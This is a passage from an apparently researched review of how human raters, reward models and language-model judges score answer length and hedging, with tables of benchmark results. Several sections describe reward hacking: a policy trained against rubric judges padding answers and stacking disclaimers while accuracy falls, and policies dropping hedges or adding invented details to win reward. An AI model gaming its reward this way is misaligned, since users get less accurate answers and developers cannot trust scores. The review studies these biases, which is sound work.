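In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, then matched its wording to its accuracy. Players relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, so they never fully recovered. Hedging five correct answers instead did less lasting damage, as players were right 66% of the time at first but 98% once the wording became reliable.

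### Reliance is not a vote

Zhou and colleagues' data show that raters don't always prefer the wording people rely on. Players relied on strengtheners slightly more than on plain statements, while raters in the four datasets slightly preferred plain text. Someone may believe an answer that begins "I'm 100% certain" and still find that opening irritating.

The size of the effect differs even more, with hedges cutting reliance by about 77 points in the game, compared with a drop of only about nine points in the preference records. Players had only the wording to go on, whereas raters read two whole answers and could choose between them for many other reasons. Players also had to decide whether to check an answer. Hedges are often meant to lower reliance, so a person can value an honest "I'm not sure" and still sensibly decide to look up the answer.

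In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models should treat overreliance, meaning too much trust in a model's output, as a central concern. They list high-stakes errors and the loss of people's own skills among the risks. Lamparth and colleagues cite this paper and work by Zhou and colleagues for the claim that raters are biased against expressed uncertainty. On these accounts, raters tend to vote against the hedges that would protect readers from overreliance.

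People who can't check an answer might take both its length and its confident wording as signs of competence. Lambert's account of why users like fuller answers and Zhou and colleagues' results for plain statements both fit this idea. If it is right, both effects should shrink when raters know the subject or have time to look things up.

None of the evidence above tests the idea directly. Players in the first Marvin experiment saw only an opening phrase, so length hardly varied. Movva and colleagues held length fixed to study other features, so their results don't show how length and those features combine.

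A direct test would show people four versions of an answer: short and plain, short and hedged, long and plain, and long and hedged. The two short versions would contain the same facts, as would the two long ones. The test would ask some people which version they prefer and others whether they would rely on it. If length already makes an answer look competent enough that one "I think" does it little harm, the hedge should lose fewer votes in the long version than in the short one. The positive interaction term added to the invented reward has the same effect. If raters instead read the hedge as a reason to distrust everything around it, they should penalize it more as the answer gets longer.

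## What reward models score higher when only length or only hedging is changed

A reward model can score thousands of near-identical answers, so researchers can test it more strictly than they can test people. They change an answer's length or hedging without changing its content, then compare the two scores, so better content can't explain any difference.

It is difficult to change an answer's length or hedging without changing its content. Adding a set phrase at the start or end leaves the content alone, but the result can read oddly. A language model can lengthen an answer more naturally, but it tends to change other things too, as Reber and colleagues showed with typos. Hedges also add words, so a test of hedging is partly a test of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark with separate tests for length and assertiveness. In its tests of biases other than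 length, one answer can be at most twice as long as the other, a loose limit that some hedging tests still don't meet.

### Hedges and the OpenAssistant reward model

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the OpenAssistant reward model, which was trained on the four datasets in which they counted hedges. The test used questions about the capitals of countries and 30 phrases that language models often produce. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with a strengthener 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86.

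Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points means the plain reply should win more than 99% of the time. The 3.2-point gap between plain and strengthened replies corresponds to about 96%. Raters had favoured plain text over either alternative by only 9%, though they were comparing whole texts that also differed in other ways.

The plain statement "It's Nouakchott" is also shorter than either "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", so a bias toward short answers could explain some of its lead. That bias can't easily explain why strengthened replies outscored hedged ones by 2.7 points, since both contain extra words. This reward model also gives longer answers higher scores elsewhere.

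A more awkward problem is that the replies may not have named a city after the phrase. Zhou and colleagues describe them as phrases "like 'I think it's'". If no city followed, as in the first Marvin experiment, "I'm not sure, maybe it's" was close to a refusal to answer, which is the kind of uncertainty raters penalise most consistently.

### The same answer with a different confidence level

Leng and colleagues changed the confidence expressed in answers while barely changing their length. They used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended the score themselves. One copy of an answer might end with "Confidence: 9" and the other with "Confidence: 2". They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

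They tested ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and the implicit reward in Tulu 2 DPO, a language model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| What the comparison shows | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer beats worse answer, no confidence scores | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
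| Worse answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with low confidence beats worse answer with high confidence | 41% | 64% |

High confidence suits a good answer, so the second row is no cause for concern. In the third row, where the answer was the worse one, the reward models should have preferred the less confident copy. But ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy only ten percentage points less often than it did for the better answer, and the quality of the answer made almost no difference for Tulu 2 DPO.

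In the last row, mismatched confidence scores cut ArmoRM's success at picking the better answer from 92% to 41%. Tulu 2 DPO lost only about 11 percentage points, so the strength of the bias varies widely between models.

RewardBench also covers chat and safety, so its "worse" answers are not always wrong. A dull but accurate answer may deserve a confidence score of 9. The test's main strength is that length can't explain the result, but it varies a stated confidence level rather than a hedge, so it supports the hedging results without replacing them.

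### From rewarding length to penalising it

Early tests of length found a strong preference for longer and more elaborate answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) compares correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that each answer comes in a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones, so a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

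The leading Skywork reward model of the time got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. Lamparth and colleagues report that it got 89.0% of the easy ones right. Wang and colleagues found similar results for a reward model they trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's 2024 preference data. It scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% on the hard ones.

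If correctness and style have additive effects on the log-odds of winning, those three figures give a rough estimate of each: being correct added about 0.8, and the richer style added about 1.1. Length alone probably added less than 1.1, because the richer style also included formatting.

Developers then tried to remove the preference by choosing their training data more carefully. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues credit these models with the best robustness to length and formatting on *RM-Bench*.

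Fein and colleagues tested three of these newer Skywork models, one of which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. They also tested a recent reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the same OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They call the OpenAssistant model DeBERTa, after the older language model it builds on. They ran both a length test and a hedging test on all five models, so their results are the most useful evidence on whether the two biases occur together.

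The length test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same Llama model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times longer without changing its answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The test measured how often the reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, first using the original correct solution and then the longer version.

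| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, so when one was padded, the padding determined which scored higher. The four newer models did much better on concise solutions but lost accuracy when the correct one was padded. The AllenAI model scored a wrong solution higher than a padded correct one in nearly 44% of cases.

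Fein and colleagues describe the newer models as overcorrected. They accept that a reward model may prefer concise solutions, but say padding alone shouldn't make a wrong solution win. All four models fail to meet this standard.

The size of the penalty is less certain, because the padded solution was a rewrite and the other two were originals. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting is designed to correct for this mismatch. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, detail at each step and context, and a small model following those instructions could easily have introduced slips or clumsy passages that deserved a lower score.

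### A hedge in front of the answer

For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They set out the order in which a capable reward model should score four versions of an answer:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an added expression of uncertainty. A correct answer should score higher when it is direct, while an incorrect one should score higher with a hedge, because the hedge at least warns the reader.

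The questions came from GSM8K (in multiple-choice form), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (wrong answers chosen to be believable), and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct wrong answer. Under the ideal order, every figure would be above 50%.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
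| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Only one of the 20 figures is above 50%. It comes from PlausibleQA, where the AllenAI model more often scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one, although it scored the direct one higher far more often on GSM8K and BigBench. The believability of PlausibleQA's wrong answers can't fully explain this, because Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged answer higher only 8.3% of the time on the same questions.

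A hedge can also make a correct answer lose its lead over a wrong one. If correct answers always won, the penalty on hedged wrong answers wouldn't matter much. In the next table, the middle column is the average over the four question sets, and the first column is that average plus the drop that Fein and colleagues report.

| Reward model | Direct correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Drop, in points |
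|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |

The average drop is 22.6 points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the direct wrong answer beat the hedged correct one more than half the time.

DeBERTa has the smallest drop, but its accuracy was already too low to fall much. The first table is a better measure of its bias against hedges, which is also milder there than in most of the newer models. So careful selection of training data, which seems to have removed or reversed the older preference for padding, did not clearly reduce the bias against hedges. Five models are too few to show whether it strengthened that bias, and they also differ in size and base model.

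Reward models that penalize padding might score hedged answers lower because they are longer. The hedge turns a four-word answer such as "The answer is Paris" into one of eleven words, well beyond a two-to-one limit.

The extra length of a hedge seems unlikely to explain most of the drop in score. About 300 words of padding lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's score by 7.5 points, whereas seven words of hedging lowered it by 27. DeBERTa scored hedged answers lower even though it scored longer answers higher, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models favoured confidence even when length was almost unchanged. Still, seven extra words might matter more in a one-line answer than in a long solution. Testing an equally long neutral opening, such as "Having read through the question, I find", would settle how much of the drop comes from length.

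Fein and colleagues tested a fairly severe hedge. Players in the Marvin game relied on answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time and on those introduced by "I think it's" 44% of the time, so a lone "I think" may also lower reward model scores less. Any hedge may lower scores less in a reply of several paragraphs than in these one-line answers.

The average scores from Zhou and colleagues implied that DeBERTa would nearly always choose a plain reply over a hedged one, but in this test it chose the direct wrong answer only 61% to 73% of the time. Since the reward model was the same, the difference must come from the phrases, the questions or what followed the phrases. A single number for the penalty on a hedge is therefore hard to defend, even for one model.

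### Is the reward model just right to prefer directness?

One could reasonably object to calling any of this a bias. A hedge expresses the writer's uncertainty, which is irrelevant to a reward model that can already identify the correct answer. For that model, adding "I'm not entirely sure" only makes a correct answer worse. The ideal order above is consistent with this, since it ranks C ahead of C+U.

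If the preference depends on the reward model's ability to identify the correct answer, it should weaken on questions where the model can't. Fein and colleagues tested this by splitting the questions according to whether the reward model had ranked the direct correct answer above the incorrect one. They then compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer in each group. These figures are averages across the four question sets.

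| Reward model | Direct version preferred when the model ranked correctly | Direct version preferred when it ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69.8% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 98.8% | 90.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.9% | 94.3% |

The three Skywork models show almost the same preference for directness when they score a wrong answer above the correct one. In these cases, they still score the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version more than 90% of the time, although hedging an answer they rated below a wrong one ought to raise its score. The AllenAI model shows a larger difference, but most of it comes from PlausibleQA, where the direct version's share falls from 84.6% to 23.5%.

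Even this difference may partly be an artefact of how the questions were split. A question counts as correctly ranked when the direct correct answer gets a relatively high score, and that same score is then compared with the hedged version's. Any random error that raises the direct answer's score therefore favours it in both comparisons. DeBERTa ranked the answers no better than chance, so it had little knowledge to draw on, yet it still shows a 16-point difference.

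The objection is weaker when one of the answers is wrong. A reward model that can identify the correct answer should not score a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B's success rate fell from 72.8% to 45.7% when a seven-word hedge was added to the start of the correct answer. The hedge therefore reversed at least 37% of the comparisons the model had ranked correctly (27.1 / 72.8 ≈ 0.37). For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the figure is at least 52%.

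Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is defensible, but these reward models apply a far larger penalty than knowledge of the correct answer could justify, and they also apply it to hedged wrong answers.

Some reward models do partly link confidence to correctness, however. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and noted which version scored highest. They then measured whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions those models could answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and practically zero for DeBERTa. Some reward models evidently hold usable information about when confidence is deserved, but a general bias towards directness obscures much of it. Fein and colleagues propose a correction that removes part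 of this bias, and it made the preference for hedges follow the models' own rankings more closely.

### Which reward models have both biases

On the maths problems, only DeBERTa seems to both score longer answers higher and score hedged answers lower. But most requests to chatbots aren't school maths problems, and the results differ for more open-ended requests.

The average correlation of 0.103 between length and reward within a prompt, mentioned earlier, came from a small Llama model's answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Fein and colleagues give the correlation for each reward model, along with the same measurement on 807 GSM8K questions. The table lists these correlations beside the padding and hedging results.

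| Reward model | Effect of padding a correct maths solution, in points | Length–reward correlation, sampled maths solutions | Length–reward correlation, open-ended answers | Drop when a correct answer is hedged, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.297 | +0.168 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.022 | +0.134 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −0.024 | +0.088 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −0.005 | +0.065 | 23.1 |
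| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | +0.030 | −0.061 | 22.6 |

DeBERTa favours length on every measure and penalises hedges as well. It is the clearest real example of the combination in the invented reward.

The three Skywork models penalise hedging and give slightly higher scores to longer answers on open-ended prompts, but they penalise padded maths solutions. The AllenAI model also penalises hedging, but it doesn't prefer longer answers on open-ended prompts, and it penalises padding more than any of the other models.

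The reversal on maths is also narrower than the padding test suggests. When the solutions varied in length naturally, the correlation between length and score was close to zero for all the newer models. They seem to penalise solutions padded far beyond the usual length, which a policy in training would rarely produce unless something else pushed it to write more.

The open-ended correlations are all small. Even +0.134 means that length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores within a prompt. A small, consistent effect can still add up over many training steps, but these correlations don't separate length from quality. Longer answers may be better, especially from a small model whose short answers are often incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reward rises with length when the extra words add information. This could explain why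 the Skywork models favour longer answers to open-ended prompts but not padded maths solutions, which repeat what the reader already has. If so, much of the positive correlation would reflect added information rather than a bias toward length itself.

Pooling the prompts makes length look more important here too. On RewardBench2, a broad set of prompts with better and worse answers, length and reward are positively correlated for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. The AllenAI model's correlation is 0.37, although it is negative within AlpacaEval prompts. The two sets contain different answers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but someone who saw only the pooled figure would expect the AllenAI model to make a policy wordier.

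Fein and colleagues measured the penalty for hedging only on short factual answers and multiple-choice questions. The nearest evidence for broader prompts comes from 257 RewardBench2 cases in which their correction for hedging changed the preferred answer. A language-model judge rated the uncertainty of the originally preferred answers at 2.40 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.29 for the newly preferred ones. This suggests that the penalty also applies outside short answers, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is there, because the sample includes only cases in which the correction made a difference.

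None of these tests varied length and hedging together in the same answers. The evidence that the Skywork models have both biases therefore combines a correlation from one kind of task with an experiment on another.

Some evidence also suggests that a policy might lengthen its answers with invented details rather than hedges. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B by a different Wang et al. (2026), which rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores to several features that a strong language-model judge disfavored, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Such details make an answer sound fuller and more confident. However, the audit did not test expressed confidence, and a policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

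If the AllenAI model's scores on open-ended prompts are typical, light training against it should instead remove hedges while leaving answers about as long as before, or slightly shorter. Preference tuning would then often make answers both wordier and less hedged with some reward models, but probably not with others.

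## Where human raters, reward models and language-model judges disagree

Human voters and some reward models both tend to favour longer answers and penalise hedging, so either kind of evaluator could push a language model towards being both wordier and less hedged. But in the studies that found this, the people and the reward models mostly judged different answers, and a fair comparison would need both to judge the same ones.

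### The same rewritten answers, shown to people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues made that comparison for length, vagueness, list formatting, jargon and flattery. For the length test, they had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, then produce a longer and a shorter version of each answer using Reber and colleagues' double rewriting method.

Three people voted on each pair. Four reward models scored both texts, and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them.

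Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which an evaluator picks the text with more of the feature, here the longer one. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's pick differs from the human majority's, and is unrelated to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the human majority and a reward model each picked the longer text in half the pairs, but never in the same pair, both would have a skew of 50% and the model's miscalibration would be 100%.

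People picked the longer text in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%, so on average they leaned in opposite directions. The human figure is consistent with 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. With so few pairs, each percentage could be off by about ten points. Even so, people almost certainly disliked the longer versions, and the models almost certainly favored them more than people did. It is less certain that the models preferred the longer versions to the shorter ones.

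This finding can be reconciled with Chatbot Arena's own votes, in which the longer answer won about 57% of the time. Arena's longer answers come from different models and often contain more, whereas these pairs stretch the same content over more words. People apparently like longer answers for the content the extra words add, and the reward models were worse at distinguishing added content from padding.

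Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the evaluators' choices. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These averages are weak evidence about length in particular, because they also include list formatting, which both people and models liked.

In a sample of 2,500 of the comparisons on which all four reward models had trained, length and vagueness had about the same correlation with the preferred answer as in the human votes on the rewritten pairs. The training labels therefore don't seem to have favoured padding. The reward models must have learned their preference for it some other way, or exaggerated a pattern that holds in only part of the data.

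The researchers then trained the reward models on pairs in which a lengthened answer was labeled as the worse one. Skew on length fell by 15.2 points, to below 50%, but disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. A reward model's average preference on length can evidently be reasonable even when it picks the wrong text in many individual pairs. People also agreed with each other less about length than about any other feature, so some of the pairs on which models and people disagree may have no right answer.

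### Sure in tone, vague in content

The reward models picked the vaguer of two texts about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is more often than random choices would have. The language-model judges' choices also differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without giving detail on any. It then rewrote the result to go deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. Neither instruction mentioned doubt or hedges. To find vagueness in the training data, the researchers asked GPT-4o to say yes or no to whether an answer was vague, again without mentioning hedges. The rewriting may have added or removed some hedges, but nobody counted them.

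The human evidence is weaker for this test than for length. The questions needed expertise, so the three voters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. Formatting may also have affected the results. In the example they give, the vague answer has eight labelled points while the specific one is in prose, and the reward models preferred more structured text in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure.

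That vague answer calls its subject "a multifaceted research area" and, like the vague answer about lentils, expresses no doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may avoid being penalized because they are harder to prove wrong. Hedging protects a writer in a similar way, but unlike vagueness, it tells the reader that the writer is unsure.

If a reward penalises "I think" but not "a good while", a policy that is uncertain how long lentils keep can avoid the penalty by dropping both the hedge and the number of days. It can then add broad statements about storage, freshness and food safety, making the answer longer and less hedged while claiming less. *PRISM-X* found that tuned models were slightly more specific than untuned ones, which suggests that trained models don't usually do this.

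### Longer because padded, or longer because fuller

Early work on language-model judges found a strong preference for length. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts, all from the same small model. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of dialogues from HH-RLHF that people had already judged. It mostly agreed with the human choice when people had preferred the longer dialogue, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one.

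Saito and colleagues used this difference in agreement as a measure of bias and found values of 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Some difference would appear even if judges and people liked length equally. Suppose both picked the longer text 57% of the time and their choices were otherwise unrelated. The judge would then agree with 57% of the human votes for longer texts and 43% of those for shorter ones, a difference of 0.14. GPT-4's figure is more than twice that, so GPT-4 probably did favour length more than people did, but the measure overstates the gap.

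Results from larger collections of verdicts are less uniform, with GPT-4's apparent preference for length stronger than people's in one collection and weaker in another. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the word counts of winning and losing answers. In Chatbot Arena, where people voted, the winners were 20% longer on average. In AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged, they were 36% and 13% longer. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 rate truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, which Zhang and colleagues think weakened its biases. The three collections contain different answers, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

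Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate an answer's length from the information that usually comes with it. They treat the answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length.

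In one test, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval prompts in several ways, and a judge compared each version with GPT-4's ordinary answer. The judge preferred the ordinary answer to the same answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information. It also preferred the ordinary answer when GPT-4 had been asked for a lengthy reply full of broad, unrelated detail. When GPT-4 had been asked for a thorough reply that covered all relevant aspects, the judge preferred that reply.

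People who judged the same answers agreed with GPT-4 about nearly everything:

| Version of the answer | Beats the ordinary answer, according to people | Beats the ordinary answer, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |

The gap between concise and detailed answers was 51 points for people and 50 for the judge. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also ranked the versions in the same order, with detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. When the researchers instead compared each version with a GPT-4 answer of similar length, the gap shrank to about 27 points for both people and the judge.

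They measure information by conditional entropy, which rises with word count, so the detailed answers can't show whether readers responded to information or to length. The pasted answers separate the two better, although repetition alone is irritating enough to lose votes.

People and language-model judges disagree again when a question needs only a short answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to say whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a reply of several hundred words, and people preferred a much shorter one. This case resembles Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded pairs, which also started from short questions.

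Newer language-model judges differ from each other as well as from people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o marked down answers that were longer only because of added filler.

### How judges treat hedges

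The most direct evidence on hedging comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert common hedges and strengtheners into existing answers, and people checked the results. The facts in each answer stayed the same, so a judge of correctness should have given the same verdict with or without the added phrase. The judges tested date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

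In one half of EMBER, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. As the judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without a hedge and 73.7% with one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it fell by only three percentage points.

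GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted more of the correct answers when they were hedged (88.5%) than when they were plain (86.5%), and slightly more of the wrong answers too. The effect is small and didn't recur for correct answers from another system, so it shows at most a mild leniency toward hedged answers.

Nine people did the same task on 100 of the answers, three for each version. They marked 87.3% of the plain answers correctly and 87.0% of the hedged ones. This is consistent with the voting records, where hedged answers did slightly worse, because people choosing an answer to use might care how sure it sounds, but people marking it against a key have no reason to. The judges, unlike the people, still penalized hedging when marking against a key.

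Human raters weren't put off by the inserted hedges, even though some are close to refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". One could defend the judges a little, since a strict marker might not accept an answer that begins this way.

The other half of EMBER gives the judge a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct one. The last column converts the changes into Bradley–Terry points, averaging the effects of hedging the correct answer and hedging the incorrect one.

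| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the correct answer hedged | Only the incorrect answer hedged | Cost of a hedge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 0.5 |

All five judges penalised hedges here, including GPT-4-turbo, which was no longer lenient once it could choose an unhedged alternative. GPT-4o, which had rejected many hedged answers when it marked them one at a time, became one of the judges least affected by hedging. The task format seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge.

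The hedge acts much like a fixed deduction. GPT-4o scored the correct answer 0.61 points lower with a hedge and the incorrect one 0.60 points lower. When both answers had a hedge, the deductions roughly cancelled, and GPT-4o chose correctly 93.1% of the time, almost the same as with no hedges. The invented reward, which deducts a flat 0.8 points per hedge, is a fair description of how these judges treated a single hedge in a short answer.

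Language-model judges ranked plain statements first, statements with strengtheners second and hedged statements last. Human raters and the old OpenAssistant reward model gave the same order.

A judge's penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. A developer relying on the second comparison would have picked the weaker model because it sounded more confident.

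Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, come closest to testing both biases in the same evaluators. They had GPT-4o write replies to questions about values, such as the importance of family, and vary them in wordiness, confidence, warmth and reading difficulty. Four language-model judges and two Skywork reward models chose between replies without being given the user's preferences. Most favoured the wordier reply, but Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured the concise one.

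The paper is inconsistent about confidence. Its results identify only GPT-4.1-Mini as favouring confident replies, while its discussion describes five of the six evaluators as leaning towards wordy and confident ones. The narrower claim seems safer. If it is right, at least one recent judge has both biases, and a preference for confidence is less general on questions of value than on questions of fact. That would make sense, since a firm tone is no evidence that an answer about how much family should matter is right.

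### Judges that work through a list

Some developers now write a checklist for each prompt instead of asking a judge which answer is better overall. The judge marks the criteria that an answer meets, and the answer's reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. This changes how length and caution affect the reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted nearly 13,000 checklist items by what they required. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A long answer therefore has more chances to earn points and little risk of losing them.

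Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using a fairly accurate judge to score its answers against checklists. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

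The same evaluators made both comparisons, so only their instructions can explain the reversal. The instructions without a checklist called for a rating of conciseness and for a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. The long answers might have done better under a plainer request for an overall preference. But the panel objected to more than length, since it also rated the trained model's factual correctness 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale.

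Checklists also reward caveats. Items asking for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the weight. Answers went from satisfying 25.6% of these items to satisfying 60.4%, the largest rise of any category. Multiplying each category's weight by its rise shows that disclaimers supplied about a fifth of the gain in checklist score.

A disclaimer differs from a hedge, though. Advice to see a doctor can end any medical answer, and it doesn't tell the reader which claim is doubtful. An answer can therefore gain disclaimers while stating every claim without hedging. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count hedges, so it's unknown whether that happened here. The number of incorrect claims did increase as the answers got longer.

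Almost half of the checklists' weight went to items that require a specific assertion, which should discourage vagueness, but only if the judge checks for the assertion. About a fifth of the ticks that the panel rejected were for answers that only touched on the right topic. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave roughly seven times as many undeserved ticks as the better one, so a policy trained against it can gain more reward from vague coverage.

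Rewards based on lists of errors create the opposite incentive. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images in detail. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and records the errors. Hedging would raise the reward because a caption can avoid errors by committing to less, for example by calling an object "A or B" or adding "possibly".

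The researchers blocked this in two ways. They instructed the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and they multiplied the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, n − n_free))

where n is the number of ambiguous phrases, n_free is an allowance that grows with the caption's length, and c sets the severity. With invented values of c = 0.1, an allowance of two and five such phrases, the reward shrinks by about 26%. The allowance leaves room for occasional honest doubt, and because it grows with length, a long caption can contain more hedges than a short one before it loses anything.

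Models trained on a single overall score from the same judge invented less but left out more, and their captions became much shorter. The judge can check each added claim against the image, so a longer caption risks a lower score. The opposite happened with the medical checklists, where adding a claim usually carried no such risk.

### Differences in sign, size and task

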